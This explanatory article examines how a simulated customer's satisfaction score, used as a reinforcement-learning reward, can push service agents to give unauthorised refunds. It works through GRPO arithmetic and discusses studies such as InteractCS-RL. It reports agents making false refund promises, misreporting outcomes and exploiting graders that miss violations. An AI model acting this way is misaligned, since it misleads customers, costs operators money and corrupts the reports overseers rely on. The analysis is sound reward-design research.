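# Simulated customer satisfaction as a reward, and how it teaches service agents to give in

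## What is a simulated customer's satisfaction score, and how does it become a reward?

Companies use language models to answer customers who want a refund, a changed booking or an explanation of a bill. Developers often improve such a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Practising with real customers would be slow and expensive, so a second language model plays the customer. It can also rate how satisfied the customer was, and some developers include that rating in the reward. The rating then affects how the first model learns to respond when a customer asks for something the business does not allow.

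In an invented example, a shop accepts returns within 30 days. On day 44, a customer asks for a refund on a 60-euro blender that works but is too loud. The shop's model looks up the order and explains that the return period is over. It offers a discount on a quieter blender, as the shop's policy allows. The customer replies that ten years of loyalty should count for something and threatens never to buy there again. The model apologises and repeats its explanation and offer. The customer leaves and rates the conversation 2 out of 5.

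The service agent is the language model in training, which acts for the shop. It writes to the customer and uses tools, which are commands that look up an order, change a booking or pay out money. The operator policy is the business's written rules, here including the 30-day limit. The simulated customer is a language model prompted with a persona (loyal, impatient) and a demand (a full refund). Its satisfaction rating here is 2 out of 5. A concession is something the service agent gives the customer that the operator policy forbids or that the agent has no grounds to give, as the refund would have been. A compliance judge is a program or language model that decides whether a dialogue followed the operator policy. It should pass the dialogue above and fail a version in which the agent paid the refund.

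### How dialogues train the agent

Training repeats the same four steps many times over.

1. The service agent and the simulated customer hold a whole conversation, and the agent calls tools along the way. The conversation stops when the customer ends it or when it reaches a fixed number of turns.
2. A formula turns the finished dialogue into one number, the reward.
3. The training program compares that number with the rewards of other attempts. The result is the advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces the dialogue.
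4. An update to the model's weights makes the words and tool calls of above-average dialogues more probable, and those of below-average dialogues less probable.

*Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for a model that the software company Salesforce runs in production. One helper model of about 30 billion parameters plays the customer, simulates the output of tools that aren't connected to a real system, and judges the finished dialogue. The helper stays frozen, so only the service agent learns.

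Most recent systems of this kind compute the advantage with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets the advantage

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

where R is the reward of that attempt. Suppose the agent plays the blender dialogue four times and earns 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training pushes the model towards the fourth dialogue, whatever happened in it. A reward of 0.4 counts against a dialogue in this group, and would count in its favour in a group with a mean of 0.2.

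If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The formula in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) adds a small constant to the divisor, which prevents division by zero in that case. Chen and colleagues discard such groups and sample new ones.

Standard GRPO also gives every turn of a dialogue the same advantage. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single dialogue may contain turns that improved the user's mood and turns that worsened it, and that the final reward cannot distinguish between them. If a service agent gives a patient explanation in one turn and an unauthorised refund in the next, training makes both more likely or both less likely.

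### Where the rating comes from

Developers can ask the simulated customer for a rating, have a separate model judge the transcript, or track the customer's mood and base the rating on it at the end.

The simplest way to get a satisfaction score is to ask the simulated customer for one. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, do this at the end of each dialogue in a food-delivery system at the Chinese company Meituan. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user writes a private thought and rates the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5 before each new message. The reward is the average of these ratings over the conversation.

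A separate judge has to predict how the customer would have felt. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a prompt for such a judge, again with a scale from 1 to 5. A reply scores 1 if it is irrelevant, is misleading or misses a key constraint, and 4 if it basically meets the need with slight flaws. A score of 3 or lower counts as dissatisfied.

It seems to matter little for the trained model whether the simulated user or an external judge supplies the score. Naous and colleagues trained the same small assistant with GRPO on each kind of score, then measured the share of items on task-specific checklists that its answers met. That share rose from 28.8% before training to 41.4% with the simulated user's ratings and 41.1% with the external judge's, a gap smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Using the external judge more than doubled the computation.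 The tasks were everyday chatbot requests with no operator policy to break, so the result doesn't show which rater is safer when the customer wants something forbidden.

The third approach infers satisfaction from mood. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) train chatbots to comfort people. Their simulated user updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the last score divided by 100 is the reward. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a coarser signal, which is +1 if the simulated user's next message expresses a positive emotion, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is negative. They compare this value across alternative replies to the same message and train on task success separately.

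Zhu and colleagues track how upset the user is and how willing the user is to trust and engage with the model. Each scenario has its own starting point, success point and failure point, scored as 0, +1 and −1. If a customer starts at 80 on the scale of negative emotion and the success point is 40, a dialogue that brings the customer down to 50 has covered three quarters of the distance and scores 0.75 on that scale. In scenarios where the user presses the model to give up a boundary, the success point is a calmer user who is still willing to talk, even if unhappy with the refusal. A firm and polite refusal can therefore earn full marks, which it would be unlikely to do if the user were simply asked how satisfied they were.

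### What the rater can see

The rater usually sees the agent's words and little else. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a Salesforce benchmark for agents that handle customer records, shows the simulated customer only the agent's visible replies and hides its private reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the database. Naous and colleagues restrict their simulated user's thoughts to things a real user could notice. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the simulated caller only hears the agent speak. The instructions for checking the caller's conduct allow for cases where the agent says it is submitting a request but never calls the tool, because the caller could not have known.

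This is realistic, since real customers cannot see the shop's database either. It also means that a refund and the mere announcement of one look the same when the simulated customer gives its rating. The conversation does not show what the refund costs the business.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) covers agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. Simulated users judged 56% of 800 failed runs to be done when the agent delivered its result. That share fell to 27% after a check of the site's actual state. In some of these runs, the agent had correctly stopped, as the user had asked, and in others it had misreported the outcome.

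Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 dialogues from retail and airline service tasks. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the dialogues they rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating was practically no evidence of success. On a larger set of dialogues, 40.2% of which had failed, a language model that played a shopper and couldn't see the tool calls did only slightly better, as 32.7% of the dialogues it rated as satisfying had failed. When a model read the full transcript, including the tool calls, and scored it as a supervisor would, 20.0% of the dialogues it rated as satisfying had failed.

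Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to access to evidence. That is plausible, but their two model raters also had different instructions. The supervisor had to prioritize policy adherence and task resolution, while the shopper rated how the conversation felt. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of access to evidence from the effect of the instructions.

### The reward formula

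Most rewards for service agents fit one general form:

R = w·S + (task success) − (penalties)

S is the satisfaction rating, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1, and w is the weight developers give it. The satisfaction term is w·S. Task success is often 1 if the database ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise. Penalties can cover costs, forbidden tool calls or long conversations.

Any of these parts can be missing. Wang and colleagues use little besides S. Gao and colleagues add a score for the quality of each turn to the final rating, and subtract a penalty for expensive actions such as compensation. Chen and colleagues have no satisfaction term. Their reward is the share of the customer's questions that the agent resolved, and a question that needs customer data counts only if the answer rests on a successful tool call. The whole reward drops to zero if the agent makes the same tool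 call twice in a row. This kind of factor is called a gate. It multiplies the reward and shrinks it when the agent has broken a rule, and a hard gate shrinks it to zero. The rule here is technical, but developers can attach a gate to the operator policy in the same way.

S is a weak measure of success, but it is included because it can capture differences in service that a check of the database misses. In the blender dialogue, the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that writes only "no" therefore gets the same score from that check as one that explains the rule, stays patient under pressure and finds something it may offer instead. Feng and colleagues note that an agent can be pleasant and still fail the task, or complete the task and still give the customer a bad experience. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) finds that a single success signal was enough for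 cooperative simulated users with a clear task, and that developers added dedicated reward models as those users became vaguer and more emotional.

Grading only the agent's replies also misses failures. Banerjee and colleagues found that it overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points in the four systems they compared. In one dialogue, the agent's answer was fine and it called the right tools in the right order, but it checked out a $15.50 order twice. The error showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

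Satisfaction was a reward long before language models played customers. Marilyn Walker and others used it in spoken-dialogue research from the late 1990s, with questionnaires to measure it. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, replaced the questionnaire with a model that estimates quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts had rated 200 recorded calls to a bus information line, and the model learned from their labels. The reward for a dialogue of T turns with final quality q was

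R = 5(q − 1) − T

so an eight-turn dialogue earned 12 points with a rating of 5 and 2 points with a rating of 3. One attraction was practical. Task success requires knowing what the caller wanted, which is easy in a simulation and hard on a live telephone line, whereas the quality estimate needed no such knowledge. Ultes could apply it to hotels, restaurants and laptops without retraining it.

Those older systems had little to give away, since they looked up information and chose among 16 to 25 types of action, such as asking, confirming and informing. Today's service agents can write any sentence and may have a tool that pays out money, so the same kind of reward now affects a much wider range of behaviour.

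### Breaking a rule, overspending and promising falsely

Discussions of lenient agents tend to run together three failures that need different checks.

- A rule violation happens in a single case. The refund on day 44 is one, and a compliance judge with the operator policy and the full transcript can detect it without looking at any other dialogue.
- Overspending happens across many cases. Each voucher may be defensible by itself while the total exceeds what the business planned to spend. The usual measure is the voucher rate, the share of dialogues in which the agent issues a compensation voucher. Gao and colleagues set a ceiling of 30%.
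- A false promise is a statement that something will be done which the agent cannot or will not do, for example that a refund is on its way when the agent has no tool for refunds.

Gao and colleagues score broken business rules and false promises separately from the voucher rate. An agent breaks a business rule if it offers a voucher before gathering enough information, even in a month when few customers receive one. If it promises a new delivery or a call from a manager, that counts as a false promise, because it can arrange neither. The voucher rate doesn't show why the agent offered a voucher, or what it promised without offering one.

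A penalty on vouchers therefore does not discourage false promises, because the agent can make them without issuing a voucher. A database check can miss them too. If the service agent tells the blender customer that the money will arrive on Friday and then does nothing, the database is still in the state that the operator policy requires, and the customer, who sees only the message, has good reason to give a 5.

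## Why does a satisfaction reward pay the agent to give in?

In the blender dialogue, the agent kept to the shop's rules and got 2 out of 5. If it had paid the refund, the customer would probably have given it a 5. Training favours the refund if the better rating adds more to the reward than the broken rule takes away.

### The break-even condition

Let S_c be the rating after a concession and S_r the rating after the best refusal the agent can manage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight on satisfaction is w, the penalty for a violation is k, and d is the chance that the compliance judge detects the violation. If the rest of the reward is the same either way, the average rewards are

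conceding: w·S_c − d·k

refusing: w·S_r

so conceding pays when

w(S_c − S_r) > d·k

The left side is what the better rating is worth, and the right side is the expected penalty. Saying that the reward "pays" the agent is shorthand, since the agent need not calculate anything or know that a reward exists.

On the 0-to-1 scale, a rating of 2 out of 5 becomes 0.25 and a 5 becomes 1.0, so the gap S_c − S_r in the blender example is 0.75. The table gives the detection rate below which conceding earns more reward than refusing.

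| Weight w | Rating gap | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | out of reach | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 75% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 8.3% |

With a weight of 1, a gap of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.5, conceding pays even if the judge catches every violation.

Developers choose w and k, but only their ratio matters here, since doubling both changes nothing. The penalty k also includes anything else the agent loses by conceding. If a database check gives 1 point for the correct final state, an agent that issues a forbidden refund loses that point, so the check works like a penalty of 1 with almost certain detection. The check doesn't catch false promises, so for those d depends entirely on whoever reads the text.

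A judge can miss a promise that the agent can't keep, as one did in a dialogue that Gao and colleagues published. A customer who disliked a meal demands a refund but refuses to send photos. The agent can issue vouchers but not refunds, yet it tells the customer that it will start the refund process immediately. The language model that graded the dialogue for business logic gave it 12 points out of 12, although its instructions count a refund promise as a fault. A single dialogue doesn't show how often this happens. But when a judge misses such a promise during training, the agent receives no penalty for it, however large k is.

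### What GRPO does to a penalty

GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, which changes the effect of a penalty. Suppose the agent plays the blender dialogue four times, with satisfaction as its whole reward. Three attempts refuse the refund and earn 0.25 each, and one pays it and earns 1.0. The mean is 0.4375 and the standard deviation is about 0.325, so each refusal gets an advantage of −0.58 and the refund gets +1.73.

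Now the judge detects the refund and subtracts 0.5, so the concession earns 0.5. The mean falls to 0.3125 and the standard deviation to about 0.108. The advantages are still −0.58 for the refusals and +1.73 for the concession. The penalty cut the concession's lead over the refusals from 0.75 to 0.25, but the advantage calculation divides by the standard deviation, which also fell to a third of its earlier value.

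With a penalty of exactly 0.75, all four attempts receive the same reward and every advantage is zero. Any larger penalty reverses the signs, giving each refusal an advantage of +0.58 and the concession −1.73, whether the penalty is 0.76 or 100.

This exact result belongs to groups with two distinct scores. If a share p of the attempts concedes and the concessions score higher, the advantages are

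concession: √((1 − p)/p)

refusal: −√(p/(1 − p))

Neither formula includes the size of the gap. If two of four attempts concede, each concession gets an advantage of +1 and each refusal gets −1. If three concede, each concession gets +0.58 and the one refusal gets −1.73, so training pushes harder against each refusal as refusals become rarer.

Most real groups have more than two different scores, because refusals differ in tone and ratings vary. Gao and colleagues' system, which also uses groups of four, scores single turns for quality, and this spreads the rewards further. Suppose the three refusals earn 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and the concession again earns 1.0. The concession's advantage is +1.52 without a penalty and +0.90 with a penalty of 0.5, so a moderate penalty does weaken the push towards conceding.

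That penalty doesn't remove the concession's advantage, though. The concession now earns as much as the best refusal, and training reinforces both because both are above the group mean. The concession's advantage turns negative only when its reward falls below the average of the three refusals, which again takes a penalty above 0.75. So in GRPO, the S_r that determines the sign of the advantage is the average over the group's refusals. An agent that refuses clumsily therefore needs a larger penalty to keep it from conceding than one that refuses well.

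The same normalization also limits what a heavy penalty can do about poor detection. Take groups with three equal refusals and one concession, and a penalty large enough to reverse the sign. The concession gets −1.73 when the judge catches it and +1.73 when the judge misses it, which averages

1.73 × (1 − 2d)

In such groups, the concession's average reward after normalization is positive whenever the judge catches fewer than half of the violations, whatever the penalty. By the break-even condition, a penalty of 10 with a 10% chance of detection should be enough to deter the concession, since the expected penalty (d·k) is 1 and the satisfaction gap is worth only 0.75. But after normalization, the concession still gets +1.39 on average. A judge that catches more violations therefore helps where a harsher penalty would not. The arithmetic changes if developers don't divide by the standard deviation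 or if they normalize each part of the reward separately.

### What makes the rating gap wide or narrow

Much of the gap comes from the prompt that defines the customer. Gao and colleagues sort their simulated customers by what they will accept:

- "Rigid Pursuit" customers insist on a full refund and reject alternatives such as coupons.
- "Preference-learning" customers prefer a refund but will negotiate.
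- "Incentive-open" customers take any form of compensation, though the amount matters to them.
- "Feedback-oriented" customers mainly want someone to acknowledge the problem.

For a Rigid Pursuit customer, S_r stays low however well the agent explains itself, because nothing the agent is allowed to offer meets the customer's demand. Developers have reason to include such customers. Gao and colleagues built their personas from logs of real service dialogues and use mostly Rigid Pursuit customers in their harder test setting.

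Vouchers seem to do little to raise these customers' ratings. In the harder setting, six models that weren't trained on the task issued vouchers in 38% to 93% of dialogues, but their average ratings were all between 1.7 and 2.2 out of 5. The model with the lowest rating gave vouchers in 92% of its dialogues. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the prompt. A customer who will accept only a refund has no reason to give a higher rating for a voucher, and an agent without a refund tool can offer the refund only in words.

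Gao and colleagues print dialogues that illustrate the satisfaction ratings. An agent that kept apologising and asking for evidence got 1 out of 5, and the one that promised a refund it couldn't pay got 2. A customer with a cold chocolate pudding declined a replacement, asked only that the restaurant be told, and gave 3. Another, whose crepe had arrived cold, accepted a small voucher after sending a photo and gave 4. The customers and models vary between dialogues, so these examples can't show how much the rating would differ between conceding and refusing in the same case.

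The gap is also wide because the simulated customer who gives the rating bears none of the cost. A 600-euro refund costs the shop ten times as much as a 60-euro one, but both can earn a rating of 5. Unless developers make the penalty grow with the amount, the reward does not reflect this difference.

A rater who doesn't know the rules widens the gap further. If the blender customer's prompt leaves out the 30-day limit, the customer has to rely on what the agent says about it. An agent that wrongly refuses a return on day 12 may then get the same score of 2 as one that rightly refuses a return on day 44. Telling the customer the rules should help, but it may not be enough. In Gao and colleagues' system, the simulated customer's context includes the compensation rules and the limits of the agent's authority, but a Rigid Pursuit customer still has instructions to reject everything except a refund.

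The gap shrinks when a customer accepts a good explanation. If the blender customer gave the refusal and the discount offer a 4, S_r would be 0.75 and the gap only 0.25. If the customer were as content with a good refusal as with a refund, the gap would be zero and the satisfaction term would no longer favour conceding. GRPO's normalization would then help the operator. In a group of three refusals and one concession with equal ratings, a penalty of 0.01 for a detected concession is enough to give it an advantage of −1.73.

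So the same agent, formula and penalty can teach the agent to give in or to refuse, depending on the customers. Training can also raise S_r by improving the agent's skill, provided the agent still refuses often enough to practise.

### A concession has to occur before training can reinforce it

GRPO compares only what the agent did. If the agent never pays a forbidden refund, no group includes a rating for one, so a reward that favours conceding has no concession to reinforce.

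If each attempt concedes with probability p, a group of four contains at least one concession with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. That is about 4% of groups for an agent that concedes 1% of the time, and 59% for one that concedes 20% of the time. A rare habit therefore spreads slowly at first and then faster. With larger groups, concessions turn up sooner. In groups of 16, the agent that concedes 1% of the time produces a concession in about 15% of groups, and a single concession among 15 equally rewarded refusals gets an advantage of +3.87.

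Training can also stall once the agent gives in every time. If it concedes in all four attempts and gets a 5 for each, every advantage is zero. If developers then add a penalty and the judge detects every violation, all four rewards fall by the same amount and the advantages stay at zero. The penalty starts to affect training only when the agent happens to refuse in one of the attempts.

Many models often give vouchers even before they are trained on the task. In the study by Gao and colleagues, five of the six models without task training gave vouchers in at least 70% of the harder dialogues, although the agent's instructions say that compensation is never mandatory. Some of those vouchers were within the rules, so the figure isn't a violation rate, but it means that training has plenty of generous attempts to compare.

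In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) trace this inclination to earlier training. Human raters tend to prefer confident replies that complete the task, so training on their preferences teaches a chatbot to agree with its users. When the chatbot gets tools, they argue, agreeable text turns into agreeable actions. They call the incentive to go ahead without good grounds "compliance bias", meaning compliance with the request, not with the operator policy. The evidence they cite for the habit of agreeing with users concerns text, and they describe the link to actions as underexamined.

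They also find a similar incentive in tests that score only whether an agent completed its task. An agent that lacks a required detail can guess, which may earn full credit, or ask, which uses up turns and may leave the task unfinished. Under most such scoring, guessing does at least as well as asking. Some graders of web agents give the same zero to an agent that stops and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. Tests of service agents can instead reward doing nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. A task-success term can thus work against a satisfaction term that rewards giving in.

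Agents also learn to concede by imitating human staff. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to copy recorded service dialogues, and Gao and colleagues warn that it then copies premature concessions too. In the harder setting, this step lowered their smaller model's voucher rate from 77.5% to 41.7% and raised their larger model's from 37.9% to 45.0%. The two rates ended up close together, as one would expect if both models had picked up the habits in the data.

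### The same problem in the economics of pay

Economists studied this kind of incentive in human jobs long before developers applied it to language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyse jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics objected that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. Her cheating is closer than neglect to a service agent's concession, because she broke a rule to raise the score.

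In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the wage is a fixed sum plus α times the measured performance. If the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best α is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more costly to the worker, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

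The numerator is the value of more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. When the tasks compete for the worker's effort, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller. The best bonus can be zero or even negative if the displaced work is valuable enough.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without those qualities and the builder can shift effort freely, a fixed wage works better than one with a bonus for punctuality. Any bonus would draw all the builder's effort to finishing on time.

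For a service agent, α corresponds to w, the weight on satisfaction. The measured task is satisfying the customer, and the poorly measured task is following the operator's policy. The harder it is to detect violations, the smaller w should be, which agrees with the break-even condition. Holmstrom and Milgrom use courtesy and customer goodwill as examples of what employers can't measure. A simulated customer, however, gives a satisfaction score after every dialogue, while policy violations take careful checking to find.

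They add that employers can restrict what workers may do when performance is hard to measure. For example, a shop could block the refund tool after day 30. This would prevent the forbidden refund, but the agent could still promise one.

Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) describes an ongoing project on whether customer surveys lead human employees to favour visible friendliness over technical quality, since customers can rate only what they notice right away.

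There is also an economic case for paying staff by satisfaction. Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt (1994) note in *Customer Satisfaction Incentives* that employees may look less far ahead than the firm does. A rude reply saves the employee time today but may lose the firm sales next year, when the employee no longer bears the consequences. Linking pay to satisfaction makes the employee bear some of that future loss now. How much the firm should rely on such pay depends on how precisely it can measure satisfaction and how short-sighted its employees are.

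*Customer Satisfaction Incentives* also recommends weighting groups of customers separately when the firm can measure some groups' satisfaction more precisely than others'. By that logic, a Rigid Pursuit customer's rating should get little weight, because it hardly depends on how well the agent refused.

This argument relies on what customers do afterwards. In the model of Hauser and colleagues, customers decide how much to buy based on reputation, the employees' efforts and the price, so their satisfaction affects future profit. A simulated customer buys nothing after the dialogue, so its threat never to return puts no sale at risk, and no later revenue makes up for the 60 euros when it gives a 5 for a forbidden refund.

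The closest human counterpart to a concession may be what marketing researchers call service sweethearting, in which frontline workers give customers free or discounted goods without authorization. *Service Sweethearting* (Brady, Voorhees and Brusco, 2012) puts the cost to firms at billions of dollars a year. *Employers feel no love for unscrupulous practice of 'service sweethearting'*, a news report on research at Florida State University, says that some employees whose rewards depend on customer satisfaction and loyalty may also engage in it. Unlike a simulated customer, who only asks for a concession, the customers in these cases knowingly collude with the employee.

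The parallel with human pay has limits. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker neglects one task because another takes up the same attention. A service agent can check the policy and be courteous in the same reply. It faces a conflict when the customer wants something the policy forbids, and more effort can't make that request permissible. The agent also has no equivalent of a worker's dislike of uncertain pay, although Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis doesn't depend on it.

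A fixed wage works in their model because people do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it among tasks as the employer asks. Under a constant reward, a model trained with GRPO keeps the habits it started with, including any inclination to please customers. Their result is therefore a reason to be cautious about the satisfaction term, but it can't show that an agent trained without that term would follow the rules.

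Developers also have an advantage over most employers, because they have the full transcript of every training dialogue, including the tool calls. Whether they can measure rule-keeping depends on how often the compliance judge gets it wrong.

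## What happened when a service agent was trained on simulated satisfaction?

The most direct experiment is the food-delivery study by Gao and colleagues, who call their training system InteractCS-RL. They included a simulated customer's rating in the reward and counted vouchers with and without it. The figures below come from the February 2026 version of the study. Gao and colleagues later presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and released the code and data.

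### The simulated complaints

The simulated customers complain that a meal arrived late, damaged, cold or incomplete, or that it tasted bad. A language model distilled their 43 personas from anonymized service dialogues. Each persona has a cooperativeness score from 1 (hostile and threatening) to 5 (patient and forthcoming), and traits such as how readily the customer volunteers information. It is then paired with one of the four demand types, from Rigid Pursuit to Feedback-oriented. The pairing follows the real data, so the most hostile customers usually insist on a full refund.

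The program adds an order worth between $5 and $50, with a merchant, a delivery record and a customer history. The agent sees the order details and any messages from the courier, but has to work out the persona and the demand from the conversation.

At each turn, the agent writes down its reasoning, replies in one to three sentences and chooses an action, either "chat" or "voucher". It may issue at most one voucher per dialogue, and issuing it is the only action that costs anything. The instructions let the agent decide whether to issue a voucher, and the training target is a voucher rate below 30%.

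During training, the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct plays the customer and also judges the agent's individual turns. In the tests, a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plays the customer, so an agent that had only learned the quirks of the first model should do worse. Each test setting has 80 customers, and each agent talks to every customer three times, for 240 dialogues per setting.

The harder and easier settings differ mainly in what the customers want. Average cooperativeness is almost the same, at 2.95 and 3.1 out of 5. But most customers in the harder setting demand a full refund, while those in the easier one accept any compensation or mainly want someone to acknowledge the problem.

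### The reward for each turn

Unlike standard GRPO, InteractCS-RL computes a separate advantage for every turn:

A = normalized (S + P − λ·v)

S is the customer's final rating, rescaled, and is the same for every turn of a dialogue. P is the judge's score for the turn. The last term applies only to turns in which the agent issues a voucher, where v is 1. A controller raises the penalty λ when the voucher rate is above the target and lowers it when the rate is below.

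For P, the judge scores the turn as 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four principles:

- The agent's strategy suits this kind of customer.
- The reply suits the stage of the conversation. The agent shouldn't propose a solution before it knows what went wrong, or keep apologising once it does.
- The reply is short, factual and free of false promises.
- The reply follows the business rules, which forbid a voucher before the agent has enough information to judge the complaint.

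A published example shows how much these principles can count against a concession. A furious customer with a late order demands a refund, and the agent offers a $10 coupon without establishing who was at fault. The judge gives that turn full marks for general quality and zero on the other three principles. The agent then politely refuses a refund and gets full marks on all four. The paper weights each principle at 0.25, so the coupon turn scores 0.25 and the refusal scores 1. That gap of 0.75 is the same as the gap between satisfaction ratings of 2 and 5. When the agent finally promises a refund, the judge gives that turn zero on all four principles.

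A better satisfaction rating still raises the reward of every turn in the dialogue, while the judge's low score affects only the turn with the coupon. But this agent never trains on satisfaction alone, because a second part of its reward discourages hasty compensation even when λ is zero.

### More satisfaction with fewer vouchers

The table gives the results in the harder setting. The supervised versions learned by imitating about 2,000 selected dialogues. The finish rate is the share of dialogues in which the agent used the required output format and kept to hard limits such as one voucher per dialogue.

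| Agent | Satisfaction (1–5) | Voucher rate | Finish rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, not trained on the task | 1.91 | 70.0% | 83.8% |
| 7B base model | 2.13 | 77.5% | 53.3% |
| 7B supervised | 2.00 | 41.7% | 94.2% |
| 7B trained with InteractCS-RL | 2.74 | 30.8% | 100% |
| 14B base model | 1.88 | 37.9% | 76.2% |
| 14B supervised | 2.15 | 45.0% | 99.6% |
| 14B trained with InteractCS-RL | 3.05 | 27.5% | 100% |

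(7B and 14B stand for 7 and 14 billion parameters.)

The supervised versions are the fairest comparison, since the base models often failed at the output format. Compared with its supervised version, the 7B agent gained 0.74 points of satisfaction, and the share of dialogues in which it issued a voucher fell by 10.9 percentage points. The 14B agent gained 0.90 points, and its voucher rate fell by 17.5 percentage points. The 14B agent's average rating of 3.05 is still only the middle of the scale. That may be as much as one can expect from customers who mostly wanted a refund that the agent couldn't pay.

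These agents clearly didn't learn to get good ratings by handing out vouchers. Vouchers may not have raised ratings much anyway, and not only among the harder customers, who are instructed to reject them. The pattern is the same in the easier setting, where many customers would take any compensation. LongCat-Flash, a large model not trained on the task, issued vouchers in 93.3% of those dialogues and got an average rating of 2.32, while the trained 14B agent issued them in 28.7% and got 3.21. According to Gao and colleagues, a simulated customer's response to an offer also depends on when it comes and whether it seems fair, so a voucher offered in the second reply may not please anyone.

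In terms of the break-even condition, the rating gap between giving a voucher and refusing one seems to have been small. Most of the harder customers wanted a refund, which the agent could promise but not issue, and the voucher rate excludes those promises.

### Did the satisfaction term raise the voucher rate?

Gao and colleagues also trained 7B agents with parts of the reward removed. They write that in the run without the voucher penalty, "the agent naturally maximizes user satisfaction by overly distributing compensation". The previous section derived this mechanism from the arithmetic, so it matters whether the runs support it.

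| Parts of the reward | Satisfaction | Voucher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, principles and voucher penalty | 2.74 | 30.8% |
| Rating and principles | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Principles only | 2.42 | 41.2% |

The run without the penalty exceeded the 30% target, so the rating and the principles together didn't keep the agent within budget. The claim that the agent gave out more vouchers to get a better rating is harder to defend. If that were the cause, removing the rating from the reward as well as the penalty should have lowered the voucher rate, but the rate was slightly higher.

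The difference between 38.8% and 41.2% is about six dialogues out of 240. Assuming the dialogues are independent, the 95% interval for the effect of adding the rating runs from a decrease in vouchers of about 11 percentage points to an increase of 6. A modest increase is therefore still possible, but these runs provide no evidence of one.

The full system also got a better satisfaction rating than the run without the penalty, 2.74 against 2.60, while giving fewer vouchers. That gap is small too, given that the full system's rating had a standard deviation of 0.10 across its three tests. But if vouchers were what pleased customers, the agent that could give them freely should have been rated higher. With a fixed penalty, the voucher rate fell to 24.6% and satisfaction to 2.52, so satisfaction didn't simply rise with the voucher rate across the runs.

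The voucher rates before reinforcement learning also give reason to doubt the claim. Gao and colleagues build their agents on the Qwen2.5 base models but don't say whether reinforcement learning began from the base version or the supervised one. For the 7B agent, those two versions had voucher rates of 77.5% and 41.7%. The agent trained without a voucher penalty, which was said to "overly" distribute compensation, had a rate of 38.8%. Its training therefore seems to have lowered the rate, whichever version it started from.

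The principles could explain this, since they penalize vouchers offered too early. They could also explain why the agent trained on them alone still issued so many. For a cooperative customer, the judge's instructions describe a good reply as one that offers appropriate compensation once it is clear that the customer wasn't at fault, so an agent can raise its score by giving a justified voucher. The 41.2% figure is the result of this particular set of principles, not a neutral baseline for an agent under no pressure to please.

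The penalty probably works. Removing it raised the voucher rate by 8 points, which is close to the smallest change that 240 dialogues can detect. In training with targets of 20% and 30%, the voucher rate settled near 20% and 28%, which also suggests that the penalty works. However, all of these tests repeat the evaluation of a trained agent, so they don't show how much the outcome would vary if Gao and colleagues trained the same agent again from the start.

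The published comparisons also omit the combination of the principles and the voucher penalty without the rating. Comparing it with the full system would show what the rating adds once a budget is in place.

### A voucher is not a violation

Even a clear rise in vouchers would not have shown that the agent learned to break rules, because an agent could follow the rules in every dialogue at a voucher rate of 38.8%, or break them at 27.5% by giving vouchers only to the customers who complain loudest.

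The closest thing to a measure of violations is the logic score, which a language model assigns to each test dialogue. Six of its 12 points are for understanding the customer and adapting to them, five are for business rules, and one is for recognizing questions outside the agent's job. Giving compensation without evidence loses the agent one point, and so does making a false promise, so an agent that did both in every dialogue could still score 10.

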